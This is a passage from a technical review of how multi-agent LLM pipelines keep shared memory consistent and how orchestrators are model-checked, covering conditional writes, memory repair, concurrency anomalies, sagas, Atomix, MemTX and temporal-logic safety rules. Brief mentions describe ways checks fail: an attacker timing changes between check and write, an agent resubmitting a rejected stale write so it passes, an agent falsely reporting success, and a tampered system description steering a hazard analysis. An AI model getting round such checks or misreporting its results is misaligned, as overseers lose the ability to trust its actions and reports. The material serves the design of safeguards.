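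To close the gap, the system that carries out the action must make the check as part of the same operation. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, use the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit and waits for approval. The agent could use a conditional write, which issues the refund only if the order is still at version 11. If another worker has refunded the order in the meantime, the order is at version 12 and the database rejects the write.

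A version number also changes for harmless reasons, such as a correction to the customer's name. Lyu and colleagues therefore store the conditions that justify the refund, such as "not yet refunded" and "within the limit", and recheck only those that a change affects. If the limit falls to £90, the refund can still go ahead, but if it falls to £50, the code blocks it. If the limit is stored in another system, however, it can change after the recheck without changing the order's version, so a conditional write on the order alone won't detect the change.

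Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these checks on a PostgreSQL database, using operations such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. They timed other changes to land between the check and the write. Under that timing, a separate check followed by a write produced unsafe writes in 45.5 percent of trials, the same rate as no check. Conditional writes produced no unsafe writes on the hazards they were designed for. Those that compared version numbers blocked 80 percent of the writes that would have been safe despite a change, while those that tested the actual conditions blocked none of them.

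The 45.5 percent figure reflects the forced timing. When changes arrived at random times, the separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2 percent of attempts. A check immediately before an action therefore prevents most accidental conflicts but protects poorly against an attacker who can choose when to make a change.

Conditional writes also have weaknesses. The condition checks missed all five hazards that Zheng and colleagues had left out of the stated conditions, which is the same problem as an undeclared input in PlanFence. The source of the version number also matters. When the code used the number in the model's request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen. When the code used its own record of what the model had read, no decisions led to unsafe writes.

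Approvals often come from a separate service, and someone can withdraw one between the check and the write. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes that the service issue a reservation, which the write uses up in the same operation that changes the data.

### Repairing records after a source changes

When someone corrects a source, a pipeline can use code to follow the links forward and repair everything derived from it, instead of checking each action. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that first withdraws all the affected records so that no agent can read them. It then rebuilds some of them and republishes only those that pass validation.

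In six existing memory systems, between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of affected records stayed available after a change. With MemoRepair none did, because it withdraws all affected records as long as the links are complete. This loses information. On ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, MemoRepair republished only 22 to 45 percent of the records it considered repairable, depending on the kind of change.

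Many of the withdrawn records may have been correct all along. StateMem's dependency pass had a similar weakness, since it flagged facts that were still true. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, separate three groups of records:

- those that depended on the corrected source when a model wrote them
- those whose correct value changes because of the correction
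- those whose stored value is wrong after the correction.

Only the last group needs repair. In that group, unlike the second, the model may have stored a wrong value to begin with. In the team's tests, the last group was about a quarter the size of the first.

### Certificates

Suppose an assistant has concluded that an order can leave today. The rule requires at least two of four carriers to be available, and according to the memory, A, B and C are available and D is not. If C turns out to be unavailable, the conclusion still holds because A and B are enough.

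Chae and colleagues call such a set of inputs a certificate. If a rule f computes a conclusion from its inputs, a certificate is any subset of them whose current values determine the result, whatever the other inputs are. Here {A, B} is a certificate, so the repair code needs links only from A and B. If the report about A is wrong, the code follows the link from A, discards the conclusion, recomputes it from all four inputs and records a new certificate, {B, C}.

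Linking only the inputs that would reverse the conclusion on their own can miss errors caused by several corrections together. In this example, no single carrier would reverse the conclusion, so none would be linked. Corrections to A and then B would make the conclusion wrong without triggering a repair. In the team's tests, this shortcut reached about 84 percent of the records that needed repair.

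With certificates, Chae and colleagues prove that after every correction, each active record has the value that follows from the current source facts. This holds for corrections in any order, including several at once. It assumes that the rules and dependencies stay fixed and that:

1. the model computes every stored value correctly from its inputs
2. the recorded links include a certificate for that value
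3. after a correction, the system recomputes everything it can reach through the links, in order, and uses all the current inputs each time.

The proof has two cases. If no path of links leads from the corrected source to a record, the record's certificate is unchanged and still forces the same value. If such a path exists, the system recomputes the record from inputs that are already correct. The sources may still contain undetected errors.

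The tests used 50 simulated episodes in which a supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and a correction for each wrong fact 20 steps later. A language model chose which memories supported each conclusion. For the longest chains of reasoning, the links it chose reached about half of the records that depended on a corrected fact, but 95 to 100 percent of those that needed repair, compared with about two thirds for random links equal in number and accuracy. In full runs, links chosen by the model or by a certificate rule reduced recomputation by 44 to 57 percent, with nearly the same final accuracy as complete links.

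Every failed repair was due to a wrong value. When DeepSeek Flash computed the conclusions, it made no calculation errors and repair missed no cases. GPT-5.6 Luna, at low reasoning effort, made 21 calculation errors, and repair missed 16 cases. In 11 of these, the stored value had been wrong from the start, and in the other 5 it came from an earlier wrong value. Across both models, the links lacked a certificate for five correctly computed values, but this caused no misses.

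A wrong value can't have a certificate because its inputs don't imply it. Suppose all four carriers are available but the model writes that the order can't leave today. No input supports that answer, so there may be no links to follow. If someone later corrects the report about D, the order can still leave, but the memory will continue to record that it can't. Better models reduce this problem. GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort and a stronger model each correctly answered all ten of the failed prompts they were given.

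Missing links would matter more in a less tidy system. When Chae and colleagues randomly deleted 10 percent of the links from a complete set, repair reached 85 percent of the records that needed it. With 25 percent deleted, it reached about 60 percent. With DeepSeek Flash, having a separate model choose the links used about 100,000 tokens per episode and saved about 2,500. Code can record certificates with almost no extra computation when it is given the rule, but few conclusions in an ordinary agent's memory follow an explicit rule. Selective links saved little work on a public benchmark of chained look-ups, where every step is necessary.

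### Checking before acting or repairing afterwards

The choice between the two designs matters most when an action can't be undone. If a refund goes out before someone corrects the record that justified it, repair can fix the record but can't recover the money. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system of the same name that can only log such a payment as a "leaked" effect. A check just before the refund would catch a correction that had already reached the owner, but not an error that nobody had discovered yet.

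PlanFence and repair also differ when a plan has no link to a declared requirement. PlanFence blocks the action, but repair never finds the plan, so the plan stays in use. In the 30 workflows that Chen and colleagues ran without checks, the plans mentioned the requirement in their text but had no links. PlanFence would have blocked all 30 actions, whereas repair would have left the 28 outdated plans in place.

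Repair works better for records that agents read but don't act on through a protected tool. If a user asks whether an order can leave today, a check on shipping actions doesn't correct the answer. With a certificate, repair can also ignore a change that doesn't affect a conclusion, whereas PlanFence requests a new plan whenever a declared input has a new version, even if the only change was a corrected typo.

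A pipeline can use both repair, to keep shared memory accurate, and a check, to protect payments, deletions and other irreversible actions. MemTX combines repair with a simpler check that blocks irreversible tool calls while certain new records have not yet been validated. For the riskiest actions, it also requires at least one fully validated record in memory, but the action need not rely on that record.

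## Several agents writing to one memory

In the shipping example, each record had one owner, so two agents could not change it at the same time. Many pipelines have no such rule, and several sub-agents may edit the same file, task list or customer record. Database engineers solved this problem decades ago for programs that read, calculate and write within a short, predictable time, but a language model can take seconds or minutes between reading and writing.

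### A flight for the wrong week

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides an agent's operation into three phases. The agent reads some records and the list of available tools, generates its next actions, and writes its results to shared memory in a single step. Khan constructs a travel booking to show what can go wrong:

| Time | Flight agent | Another agent | Date in shared memory |
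|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads the trip date and starts drafting the booking | | 14 June |
| 1 | Still generating | Changes the date at the user's request | 21 June |
| 2 | Books a flight for 14 June | | 21 June |

No part of the system malfunctioned. The date was correct when the flight agent read it, and the booking request was valid.

The risk grows with the length of the generation phase. Suppose other agents change the trip record at random moments, once every ten minutes on average. The chance of a change within t seconds of reading it is 1 − e^(−t/600). This is about 0.002 percent for a database transaction that takes 10 milliseconds and about 5 percent for a model that generates for 30 seconds.

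Long generation also makes the standard remedies less efficient. A lock on the record keeps other agents waiting while the model generates, and repeating an operation means running the generation again.

### Four anomalies and five levels

Khan defines four anomalies, or ways in which operations can interfere with each other. The flight booking is an example of stale generation. This anomaly occurs when an agent reads a record at time r and writes its results at time w, and another agent changes the record's value between r and w. The table shows an example of each anomaly with two agents, A and B.

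| Anomaly | Agent A | Agent B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | Reads 14 June and drafts a booking | Changes the date to 21 June before A finishes | A books the old date |
| Causal cascade | Writes a plan to stay in Berlin, then withdraws it | Reads the plan before A withdraws it, and chooses a Berlin hotel | B's choice stays in memory without a valid basis |
| Tool-effect reordering | Issues two calls, to save a new date and then to tell B to book | Gets the message before the new date arrives in memory | B books a hotel for the old date |
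| Phantom tool | Plans to use a rail-booking tool | Removes that tool while A is generating | A calls a tool that no longer exists |

Reordering can occur with only one agent, whenever an operation issues at least two effects and they happen in a different order from the one in which they were issued. Agent B in the table only makes the consequence visible.

Khan then defines five levels of protection. L0 allows all four anomalies. L1 excludes stale generation, L2 also excludes causal cascades, L3 also excludes reordering, and L4 also excludes phantom tools. Khan chose this order from 24 possible ones for practical reasons. A system that prevents causal cascades but not stale generation fits none of the five levels, although it is safer than L0.

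### Locks, snapshots and checks at commit

With locking, the flight agent locks the trip record before reading it, and nothing else can change the record until the booking is complete. This prevents stale generation, but the user still gets a flight on 14 June because the change to 21 June comes too late. Khan's implementation drops any operation that needs a locked record, so the change is lost unless an agent submits it again.

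A lock prevents conflicts only if it covers the whole generation phase. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents that cancelled or modified the same orders. Locks held only during each tool call allowed 4.9 conflicts per run, about as many as no locks. A lock held for the whole task allowed none, but it also delayed agents working on different orders.

Snapshot isolation gives each operation a frozen copy of the memory from one moment, so an agent never combines an old date with a newer hotel booking. But a snapshot doesn't prevent stale generation. The flight agent's snapshot was correct at time 0, and it will still show 14 June however long the agent takes. Khan used a model checker, which is a program that explores the possible runs of a small model. It found a run in which every read matches its snapshot but the generation is still stale.

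To rule out stale generation without locks, the code has to validate the operation at commit, when its results become permanent. Like the conditional writes for refunds, this check rejects the results if anything the agent read has changed. The agent then starts again with 21 June, and the user gets the right flight, as long as the booking waits until the check passes.

Some versions of snapshot isolation skip this check for operations that write nothing. In Khan's tests, three agents handled support tickets, and one sometimes read the first version of a ticket and handed over to the next agent without writing to memory. This caused stale generation in 3 of 100 sessions. Serialisable snapshot isolation also validates read-only operations, which prevents this problem.

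### Working out what an agent has read

Validation requires a list of everything the agent read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes how a server can compile this list without extra code in the agent. Agents fetch records from the server through ordinary web requests, and the server logs the version of each record it delivers. When an agent tries to write, the server briefly locks the store and compares the logged versions with the current ones. If they match and the agent's own record hasn't changed, the server accepts the write. Otherwise it rejects the write, and the agent has to read again and retry.

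In one example, several agents work on a software bug. Two of them read version 3 of a shared database description, which specifies PostgreSQL. A third agent then switches the project to SQLite, which creates version 4. The first two agents write a migration script and test data for PostgreSQL, which is now the wrong database. The S-Bus server rejects both, and the agents redo them for SQLite.

Khan also had four agents design data pipelines together, with one component each. With the check turned off, 590 of 639 commits followed an out-of-date read, compared with none of 638 when it was on. But the server rejected about 15 attempts per trial, and each trial had about 16 successful commits, so agents needed nearly two attempts for every successful write.

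It is less clear that S-Bus improves the final result. In 600 trials where each agent had its own record, the output was coherent whether the agents worked from fresh or stale data. When all agents edited the same record, the final text contained contradictions in every trial with S-Bus, compared with 86 percent of trials when later writes replaced earlier ones. S-Bus had preserved all the contributions, including those that contradicted each other.

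The server also can't detect every use of a record, because an agent can rely on something it read earlier in the conversation. Of the records agents used in one workload, they fetched only 26.1 percent in the same step. The log also keeps earlier requests, but Khan estimates that it covers less than 70 percent of genuine reads in that workload. S-Bus's machine-checked proofs apply only to reads in the log. The inherited plans that S-Bus missed in the PlanFence tests are examples of reads outside the log.

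### What the proofs cover

For the four anomalies, Khan used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. The work has 274 proof obligations, which are statements that Verus has to confirm. Some concern detectors, programs that search a log for anomalies. Khan proves that the detectors are sound and complete, meaning that they report an anomaly exactly when the log meets the formal definition. The detector for causal cascades uses a broader definition, because an ordinary log doesn't record which operations an agent later withdrew. It looks for values that no surviving write produced, so it can wrongly flag a value that was in memory from the start.

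Other obligations concern runtimes, the code that controls the agents' access to memory. Khan proves that a runtime can reach each level, but the tests with real agents cover only part of the range:

| Level | What the runtime adds | How Khan tested it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Locking, or validation at commit | Live agents |
| L2 | A record of which operations depend on which, so that withdrawing one cancels its dependents | Replayed sessions from live agents |
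| L3 | Release of effects in the order in which the agent issued them | Artificial schedules and one test on a released framework |
| L4 | A fixed copy of the planned tool's definition, or a check that it hasn't changed | Artificial schedules |

Of the three L1 runtimes, one uses locks and two use snapshots. The runtime that skips read-only operations prevents stale generation only if every operation writes something. At L4, a fixed copy of a tool's definition can't keep an outside service running after its provider shuts it down.

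The trusted base includes Verus and its standard library, two assumptions about how the proof represents names and empty values, and three unproved statements about the lock that makes operations run one at a time. The proofs do not cover whether agents write sensible values.

Khan's model also assumes that generation is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output, but real language models often vary. The proofs don't use this assumption, and the runtimes prevent the anomalies either way, but it affects how to interpret what a detector finds. A stale read did no harm if the agent would have done the same thing with the fresh value, and when the model's output varies, we can't determine that from the log alone.

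Khan took stale reads from the test logs and ran the same agents again with the fresh value. An agent that reviewed a document changed its decision in all 43 cases, and one that resolved support tickets changed its decision in 18 of 33. An editor that wrote its text without relying on the earlier version never changed its decision in 100 cases. A count of stale generations can therefore greatly overstate the harm, depending on what the agents do.

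### Tests with live agents

How often stale generation occurs depends mostly on how the agents share memory. Khan found it in 100 percent of sessions when two agents both had to read a document before either wrote to it, in 35 percent of the support-ticket sessions, and in 1 percent when the agents worked one after the other. Khan designed these workloads to produce different rates, so the rates are not estimates for real pipelines. In scenarios modelled on the public examples of two agent frameworks, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 sessions without one. It also did not occur in 600 logs from an existing collection of agent runs, though few of those runs had agents reading and changing the same records.

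To test L2, Khan ran 200 sessions with each of three models. A planner wrote a plan, an executor read it and recorded a result, and a supervisor could then retract the plan. The supervisors retracted 120 plans: 89 with Llama 3.2, 31 with GPT-4o-mini and none with Claude Haiku 4.5. The executor's result stayed in memory in all 120 cases without protection and in none with the L2 runtime, which cancels every operation that depends on a retracted one. This follows from the proof, so the test mainly confirms that the code works with real agents. It doesn't show whether the supervisors were right to retract the plans. Each retraction under L2 also discarded the executor's work.

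Serialisable snapshot isolation used about 8 percent more tokens than no protection in one of three workloads, with no clear difference in the other two. Locking used about as many tokens as no protection in two workloads. In the third, which handled support tickets, it used up to 1.6 times as many with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

This overhead may be low partly because the runtimes discarded work without repeating it. In the document workload, both methods dropped the reviewer's write in every session. In a separate experiment where agents repeated discarded work, the extra tokens rose in proportion to the share of attempts that failed, at roughly one additional generation per failure. Validation therefore adds little overhead when conflicts are rare, but much more when many agents compete for the same record.

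### Lost updates and reordered effects in real software

Khan found a deployed system with a lost update, in which one write erases another's contribution, but none with stale generation between agents, which is a more complex problem. Users of deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, reported that their to-do list disappeared when the agent finished working. A later step had returned an empty value for the list, and the underlying framework, LangGraph, replaced the existing list with it without an error message.

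Khan reproduced the bug with two to-do items, and both disappeared. Neither was lost when Khan added deer-flow's own fix, a function that merges each update into the existing list. Khan also proved, for a simplified model of LangGraph, that a function that appends every contribution never loses one. But the fix caused another problem, because a LangChain component had declared the same list with an incompatible type. Every component that writes to a shared record has to use the same rule for combining updates.

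Agents writing to one memory at the same time can cause the same kind of loss as the deer-flow bug, which was not caused by a slow model. When Khan had four agents add their next steps to a shared plan in Letta, a system for agents with long-term memory, 18 of 24 additions disappeared.

LangGraph can also reorder the effects of tool calls, because its standard component runs all the calls a model issues in one turn at the same time. Khan asked models to set up a database in five steps, ending with opening it to live traffic. GPT-4o-mini issued several calls together in all 30 turns, and in 22 of them the effects happened in the wrong order. In some runs, traffic went live before the database existed. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem by issuing one call at a time. The tools and their delays were simulated, so the rate in real use may be very different.

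A developer would have trouble finding this fault because LangGraph lists the results in the order the model issued the calls. Running the calls one after another, as the L3 method requires, kept the right order in all 33 turns with several calls, but it loses the time saved by running them in parallel.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Discarding a stale write protects the memory, but it doesn't undo actions already taken outside it, such as booking a flight or sending an email. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts a database method called the saga, which pairs each step with a compensating step that reverses it. For steps T₁ to Tₙ, the developer defines compensating steps C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the code runs Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂ and so on back to C₁.

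Suppose a trip needs a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the code cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, in that order. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on which, so the agents can replan only the affected part of the trip.

Compensation rarely restores the original situation exactly. An airline may charge a fee for cancelling a booking, and another agent may already have acted on that booking. SagaLLM deliberately lets agents see each other's unfinished work, because hiding it would require holding locks for a long time. Chang and Geng tested the system on four planning problems with models from early 2025, including a Thanksgiving dinner disrupted by a delayed flight. These tests are weak evidence of how reliably it would cancel real bookings.

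### Holding effects back

Atomix instead delays effects that nobody can undo. A developer writes an adapter for each tool, which tells Atomix what the tool reads and changes and which of three classes its effects belong to:

- Reversible effects, such as a refundable hotel booking, happen immediately, and Atomix compensates for them if the task fails.
- Bufferable effects, such as changes to local files, wait until the task commits.
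- Irreversible effects, such as emails, also wait. The agent receives only a notice that the call is in the queue.

A group of actions that must succeed or fail together forms a transaction. When all its tool calls have returned, the orchestrator seals it, and nothing can be added afterwards. Each transaction T has a time stamp e(T). Each shared resource r has a counter called a frontier, which the orchestrator advances to a given time only when every earlier transaction on that resource has finished. T can commit only if

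frontier(r) ≥ e(T)

for every resource r that it read or may change. The email therefore goes out only when no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. If an earlier transaction has meanwhile changed something that T read, Atomix aborts T, and the agent can try again.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 tasks that failed before an email should have gone out. Atomix sent none of the emails, while a system that relied on compensation sent 400. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in a control test without failures. Two other methods matched these results but needed more code for each tool.

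These results depend on correct adapters. When the researchers deliberately put the email tool in the wrong class, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Every call also has to pass through an adapter, and the orchestrator must not advance a frontier too early. If an agent hangs, other transactions on the same resource may have to wait until the orchestrator stops waiting for that agent.

Atomix can't guarantee that two irreversible effects either both happen or neither does. If a transaction includes a payment and an email, Atomix releases them one after the other, and the email may fail after the payment has gone through. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the tools can prevent this. The payment and email services would have to support a joint commit, and most such services don't.

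### Holding beliefs back

MemTX applies a similar delay to the memory itself. In the system that Li and colleagues built, a new record starts as a draft, which other agents normally can't see. Before the draft becomes a committed record, code checks that:

1. the agent is confident enough in it, or its source is authoritative enough
2. it is valid at the current time
3. it doesn't conflict with another record
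4. none of the records it came from is about to be withdrawn.

If another agent has committed a different value for the same field since the transaction began, the code rejects the late write, even if it comes from a more authoritative source. Pending drafts also trigger MemTX's block on irreversible tool calls.

Li and colleagues checked all 5.5 million states that the code can reach with up to four records, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps. None violated the rules for blocking actions and repairing records. They also found and fixed a bug in how the code handled aborted transactions. Larger configurations could still contain errors.

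The team then compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 test cases. MemTX came first with four of five models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX succeeded in 76 percent of cases and the best alternative in 78 percent, a statistical tie. In a separate set of 24 refund tasks, only MemTX avoided harmful refunds with every model. Li and colleagues designed the cases around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent and wrote their own versions of most of the competing systems, so the comparison probably favours MemTX.

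A harder set of tests exposed two weaknesses. In the first, the code correctly rejected an outdated write, but the agent submitted it again in a new transaction. The new transaction's snapshot already contained the newer value, so the write no longer counted as late and could replace that value if its source had more authority. A retry is safe only if the agent reads the memory again and generates a new write from it. In the second, agents copied private information into a shared summary without recording where it came from. Every method failed all of these cases because none could trace a source that the agent hadn't declared.

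### The same flight under each system

Suppose now that the airline ticket is non-refundable and the date changes while the flight agent is generating. The published rules of the four systems lead to different outcomes:

| System | What happens to the booking |
|---|---|
| SagaLLM | It goes through, and cancelling it later doesn't recover the money |
| S-Bus | The server rejects the agent's write to memory, which prevents the booking only if the agent books after the write |
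| MemTX | It has to wait while the new date is a draft, but can go ahead once the new date is committed |
| Atomix | It fails if the date change has the earlier time stamp; otherwise the date change waits until the booking is complete |

MemTX allows the booking because it checks for pending drafts, not for changes to the date that the agent read. Atomix does check for such changes, but only if the adapter lists the trip date among the things the booking depends on. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made such lists too narrow, 66 of 200 trials ended in a conflict.

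## Specifying and model-checking the orchestrator

Locks and commit checks control how agents read and write shared memory. The orchestrator must also act in the right order, for example by waiting for the risk calculation before it invests the user's $1,000. Developers can check this before deployment if they describe the orchestrator as a finite set of states and write each rule in a logic that a program can evaluate.

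### Searching every reachable state

Ordinary logic can express that the risk calculation has finished, but not that it must finish before the investment starts. Temporal logic adds operators for time. Allegrini and colleagues state their rules for orchestrators in computation tree logic (CTL), which considers every way in which a run could continue. Three operators are enough to read most of them:

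| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AG p | On every possible run, p holds at every moment |
| AF p | On every possible run, p holds now or at some later moment |
| EF p | On at least one possible run, p holds now or at some later moment |

"Every request eventually gets a response" becomes AG(request → AF response), where the arrow means "if … then". Linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language, describes one run at a time, so it doesn't use A and E. The same rule in LTL is G(request → F response).

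Suppose the financial planner's task graph is a chain: gather the data, calculate the risk, invest. Each subtask is waiting (W), running (R) or completed (C), which gives 27 combinations. If the orchestrator starts a subtask only when the previous one has completed, it can reach just seven of them:

WWW → RWW → CWW → CRW → CCW → CCR → CCC

A model checker begins in the first state and follows every possible transition until it finds no new states. For a safety property, it looks for a violation along the way. If a programmer makes the mistake that OpenAI warns about and treats a completed "create" action as a completed subtask, the orchestrator can go from RWW to RRW. The checker then returns the run that led there, called a counterexample, in which the orchestrator starts the data subtask and then starts the risk calculation too early. For a liveness property, the checker looks for a run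 that can continue forever without the required event.

Wherever the language model has a choice, the checker explores every option in the finite model instead of predicting which one the language model will take. A rule that passes therefore holds for every such choice, provided that the finite model matches the real program. Li and colleagues searched MemTX's 5.5 million states in the same way.

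### Thirty properties of an orchestrator

Allegrini and colleagues describe two models. One of them, the host-agent model, covers the orchestrator, including the registry where it looks up suitable agents and tools. This model has 16 properties.

The task-lifecycle model has 14 more properties and covers a single subtask, which can be in any of 11 states. A subtask begins as "created" and may wait for other subtasks before an agent or tool starts on it. If it fails, the orchestrator can retry it or choose a fallback. It should end as "completed", "error" or "canceled". One of the lifecycle properties is that a subtask can become "completed" only if it was in progress just before.

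Three of the host-agent properties, in slightly simplified notation, are:

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| A subtask starts only after its parents have completed | AG(invoke(i) → every parent of i has completed) |
| Every invoked subtask eventually returns a result | AG(invoke(i) → AF return(i)) |
| The user gets a response only after the orchestrator has invoked every subtask | AG(response → every subtask has been invoked) |

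All three sound like things any orchestrator should do, but each guarantees less than it seems to.

The parent rule holds in all seven states of the planner, but it requires only that a subtask's parents have completed, not that their results are correct. The investment can therefore start even if the risk agent used an outdated risk profile or falsely reported success. The rule also depends on the graph that the language model wrote. If the plan lacks an arrow from the risk calculation to the investment, the investment has no parents, and the planner can invest first without breaking the rule. To prevent this, a developer needs a rule that names the two subtasks: AG(invoke(invest) → completed(risk)).

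The return rule fails if a tool never responds. When the market-data service hangs, the planner stays in RWW forever, and a checker will find that run unless the developer adds the assumption that every call gets a response. Allegrini and colleagues list this assumption as two further properties, one for calls to agents through A2A and one for calls to tools through MCP. Assuming them comes close to assuming the return rule itself. A timeout is better. If the orchestrator records a failure after 60 seconds and counts that as a return, the rule no longer depends on the outside service. However, a timeout does not show whether the bank made the investment, so an automatic retry could invest the money twice.

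The response rule requires only that every subtask has been invoked, not that it has finished. In state CCR, the planner could tell the user that the money is invested while the bank is still processing the order and might reject it. Requiring every subtask to end as "completed" would prevent this, but the planner could then never report a failure. A better rule would allow a response once every subtask has ended as "completed", "error" or "canceled".

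The properties can also conflict. Suppose the risk calculation fails permanently. Under the parent rule, the investment can never start, and under the response rule, the user can't get a response until the investment has started. But another property requires every request to receive a response eventually. The orchestrator can satisfy all three only by removing the investment from the task graph. Otherwise, the user never learns that the calculation failed. Each rule is reasonable on its own, and a developer could easily miss the conflict, but a model checker would find it once the model included permanent failures.

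Allegrini and colleagues define these properties and explain which attacks they would help prevent, but they do not check a deployed system. They leave it to future work to derive models automatically from code and check them. They also assume that the module vetting outside agents and tools works correctly, which makes it part of the trusted base.

### From a small model to a real workflow

The number of states grows quickly with the number of subtasks. If each subtask has 11 states, ten subtasks have 11^10, or about 26 billion, combinations, although dependencies make many of them unreachable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies demonstrated model checking on realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

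Fixed workflows are easier to check. *Agentproof* (2026) automatically extracts the workflow graph from programs written in four agent frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. It can check whether a workflow can reach a destructive tool, or whether human review always occurs between two sensitive actions. This takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows, 27 percent had structural defects such as dead ends, and 55 percent broke a rule that required human approval. The researchers selected the workflows, so these figures don't estimate how common the problems are in general.

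Dantas and colleagues point out that such tools need the graph in advance, while most deployed agents write their plans as they go. One solution is to check each new plan before it runs. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language for workflows that cannot deadlock, meaning agents never wait for each other forever. A language model can write a workflow in this language at run time, and the system executes it only if a parser and a validator accept it. But the work does not yet cover model calls that never return, which also break the return rule.

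### AgentVerify

AgentVerify, a framework from 2026, applies LTL to an agent's memory and tools. Khan, whose concurrency proofs concern records of reads and writes, considers its approach better suited to checking safety rules across a complex orchestrator. AgentVerify models the orchestration code as a finite-state machine and treats the language model as a component that may return anything. It has 23 rule templates in four groups, two of which cover memory integrity and tool use:

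| Group | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Memory integrity | Personal data does not leak through memory; reads are consistent; the agent saves a buffer before it overflows |
| Tool use | A high-risk call needs prior approval; the agent does not delete something and then send an email; it uses only tools on a permitted list |

The rule about deletion and email could be written in LTL as G(delete → ¬F email), where ¬ means "not". Checking actions one at a time can't enforce this rule, because each action may be harmless on its own. The memory rules concern only events inside the pipeline, so they would not catch the planner's outdated risk profile.

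AgentVerify's evaluation used 15 synthetic scenarios with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo. Its analysis of complete logs was 86.67 percent accurate (13 of 15). A simpler method, which checks conditions before and after each action but not sequences of actions, was 80 percent accurate (12 of 15). The difference was not statistically significant. Hand-written rules without temporal logic were 46.67 percent accurate.

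These results measure how well AgentVerify finds violations in completed runs. They do not come from a search of all possible runs, so they provide no evidence of a guarantee that covers every run. Someone also has to map real events to the model's states by hand. Dantas and colleagues rate this study and 11 others at high risk of bias, a rating they use for preprints and early-stage papers with thin evaluations, unquantified claims or a language model as judge.

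### Deriving rules from possible harm

A model checker can only check the rules it receives. One systematic way to find them is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that is common in aviation. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it as a chain from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to the constraints that prevent them. A hazard, in the definition that *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) takes from the method's handbook, is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. For the financial planner, the chain could look like this:

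| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | The user loses money they can't afford to lose |
| Hazard | The user's money is in a fund riskier than they accept |
| Unsafe control action | The orchestrator starts the investment before the risk calculation has completed |
| Constraint | AG(invoke(invest) → completed(risk)) |

This produces the rule that the general properties lacked. An outdated risk profile can lead to the same hazard. The constraint could be that the user confirmed the profile within the last 30 days. Code can check this constraint, but meeting it only makes an outdated profile less likely.

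Some constraints apply after a hazard has occurred. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) expresses these as "if-then" statements. For instance, if the planner has bought an unsuitable fund, it must stop buying and alert the user.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, follow this process for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. They list the people the agent affects, what each of them values and how the agent could harm those interests. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting, and its email to colleagues reveals the reason. The researchers turn the user's interest in privacy into a data rule that no email may contain information that should be kept private from its recipient. They turn the other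 attendees' interest in prompt news into a temporal rule that the agent must email each attendee immediately after every change to an event.

These rules can also conflict. The data rule covers anything derived from private information. Read strictly, that includes the meeting's new time, because the agent chose it to make room for the appointment. The agent would then have to email Bob without telling him when the meeting is. Doshi and colleagues let the user release information by confirming it, which resolves the conflict but interrupts the user.

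They also modelled the agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches every run up to a chosen length. The analyser quickly found a run that leaked private data when the model had no rules. It found no such run after the rules and confirmation steps were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants. Runs longer than the chosen length could still contain a leak, and the team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

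A language model can carry out much of a hazard analysis, but its mistakes affect every rule derived from it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that uses a model this way and identifies hazards including unlogged model calls, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report issued with unresolved validation errors.

### Translating rules from ordinary language

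Most people write rules in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into logic. Dantas and colleagues call this step the bottleneck, because language models got the meaning right in only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations on the *Planetarium* benchmark (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, July 2024). That figure is often less relevant than it looks, because the benchmark does not concern safety rules.

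Planetarium tests translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a starting situation and a goal so that a conventional planning program can find the steps between them. Its problems come from three simple domains: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Code converts each translation and its reference into graphs, adds any facts that the goal implies, and checks whether the graphs match. A translation can therefore pass even if it states the problem differently from the reference.

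Of the problems GPT-4o wrote, a program could read 96.1 percent and solve 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent were correct. For about 70 percent, therefore, a planner would have found a valid plan for the wrong problem. The 34.2 percent figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model that the researchers had trained on the task. Many errors came from models adding object types that the domain did not use, so part of the gap reflects a difference in conventions. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for this range "Very Low", the lowest rating they use.

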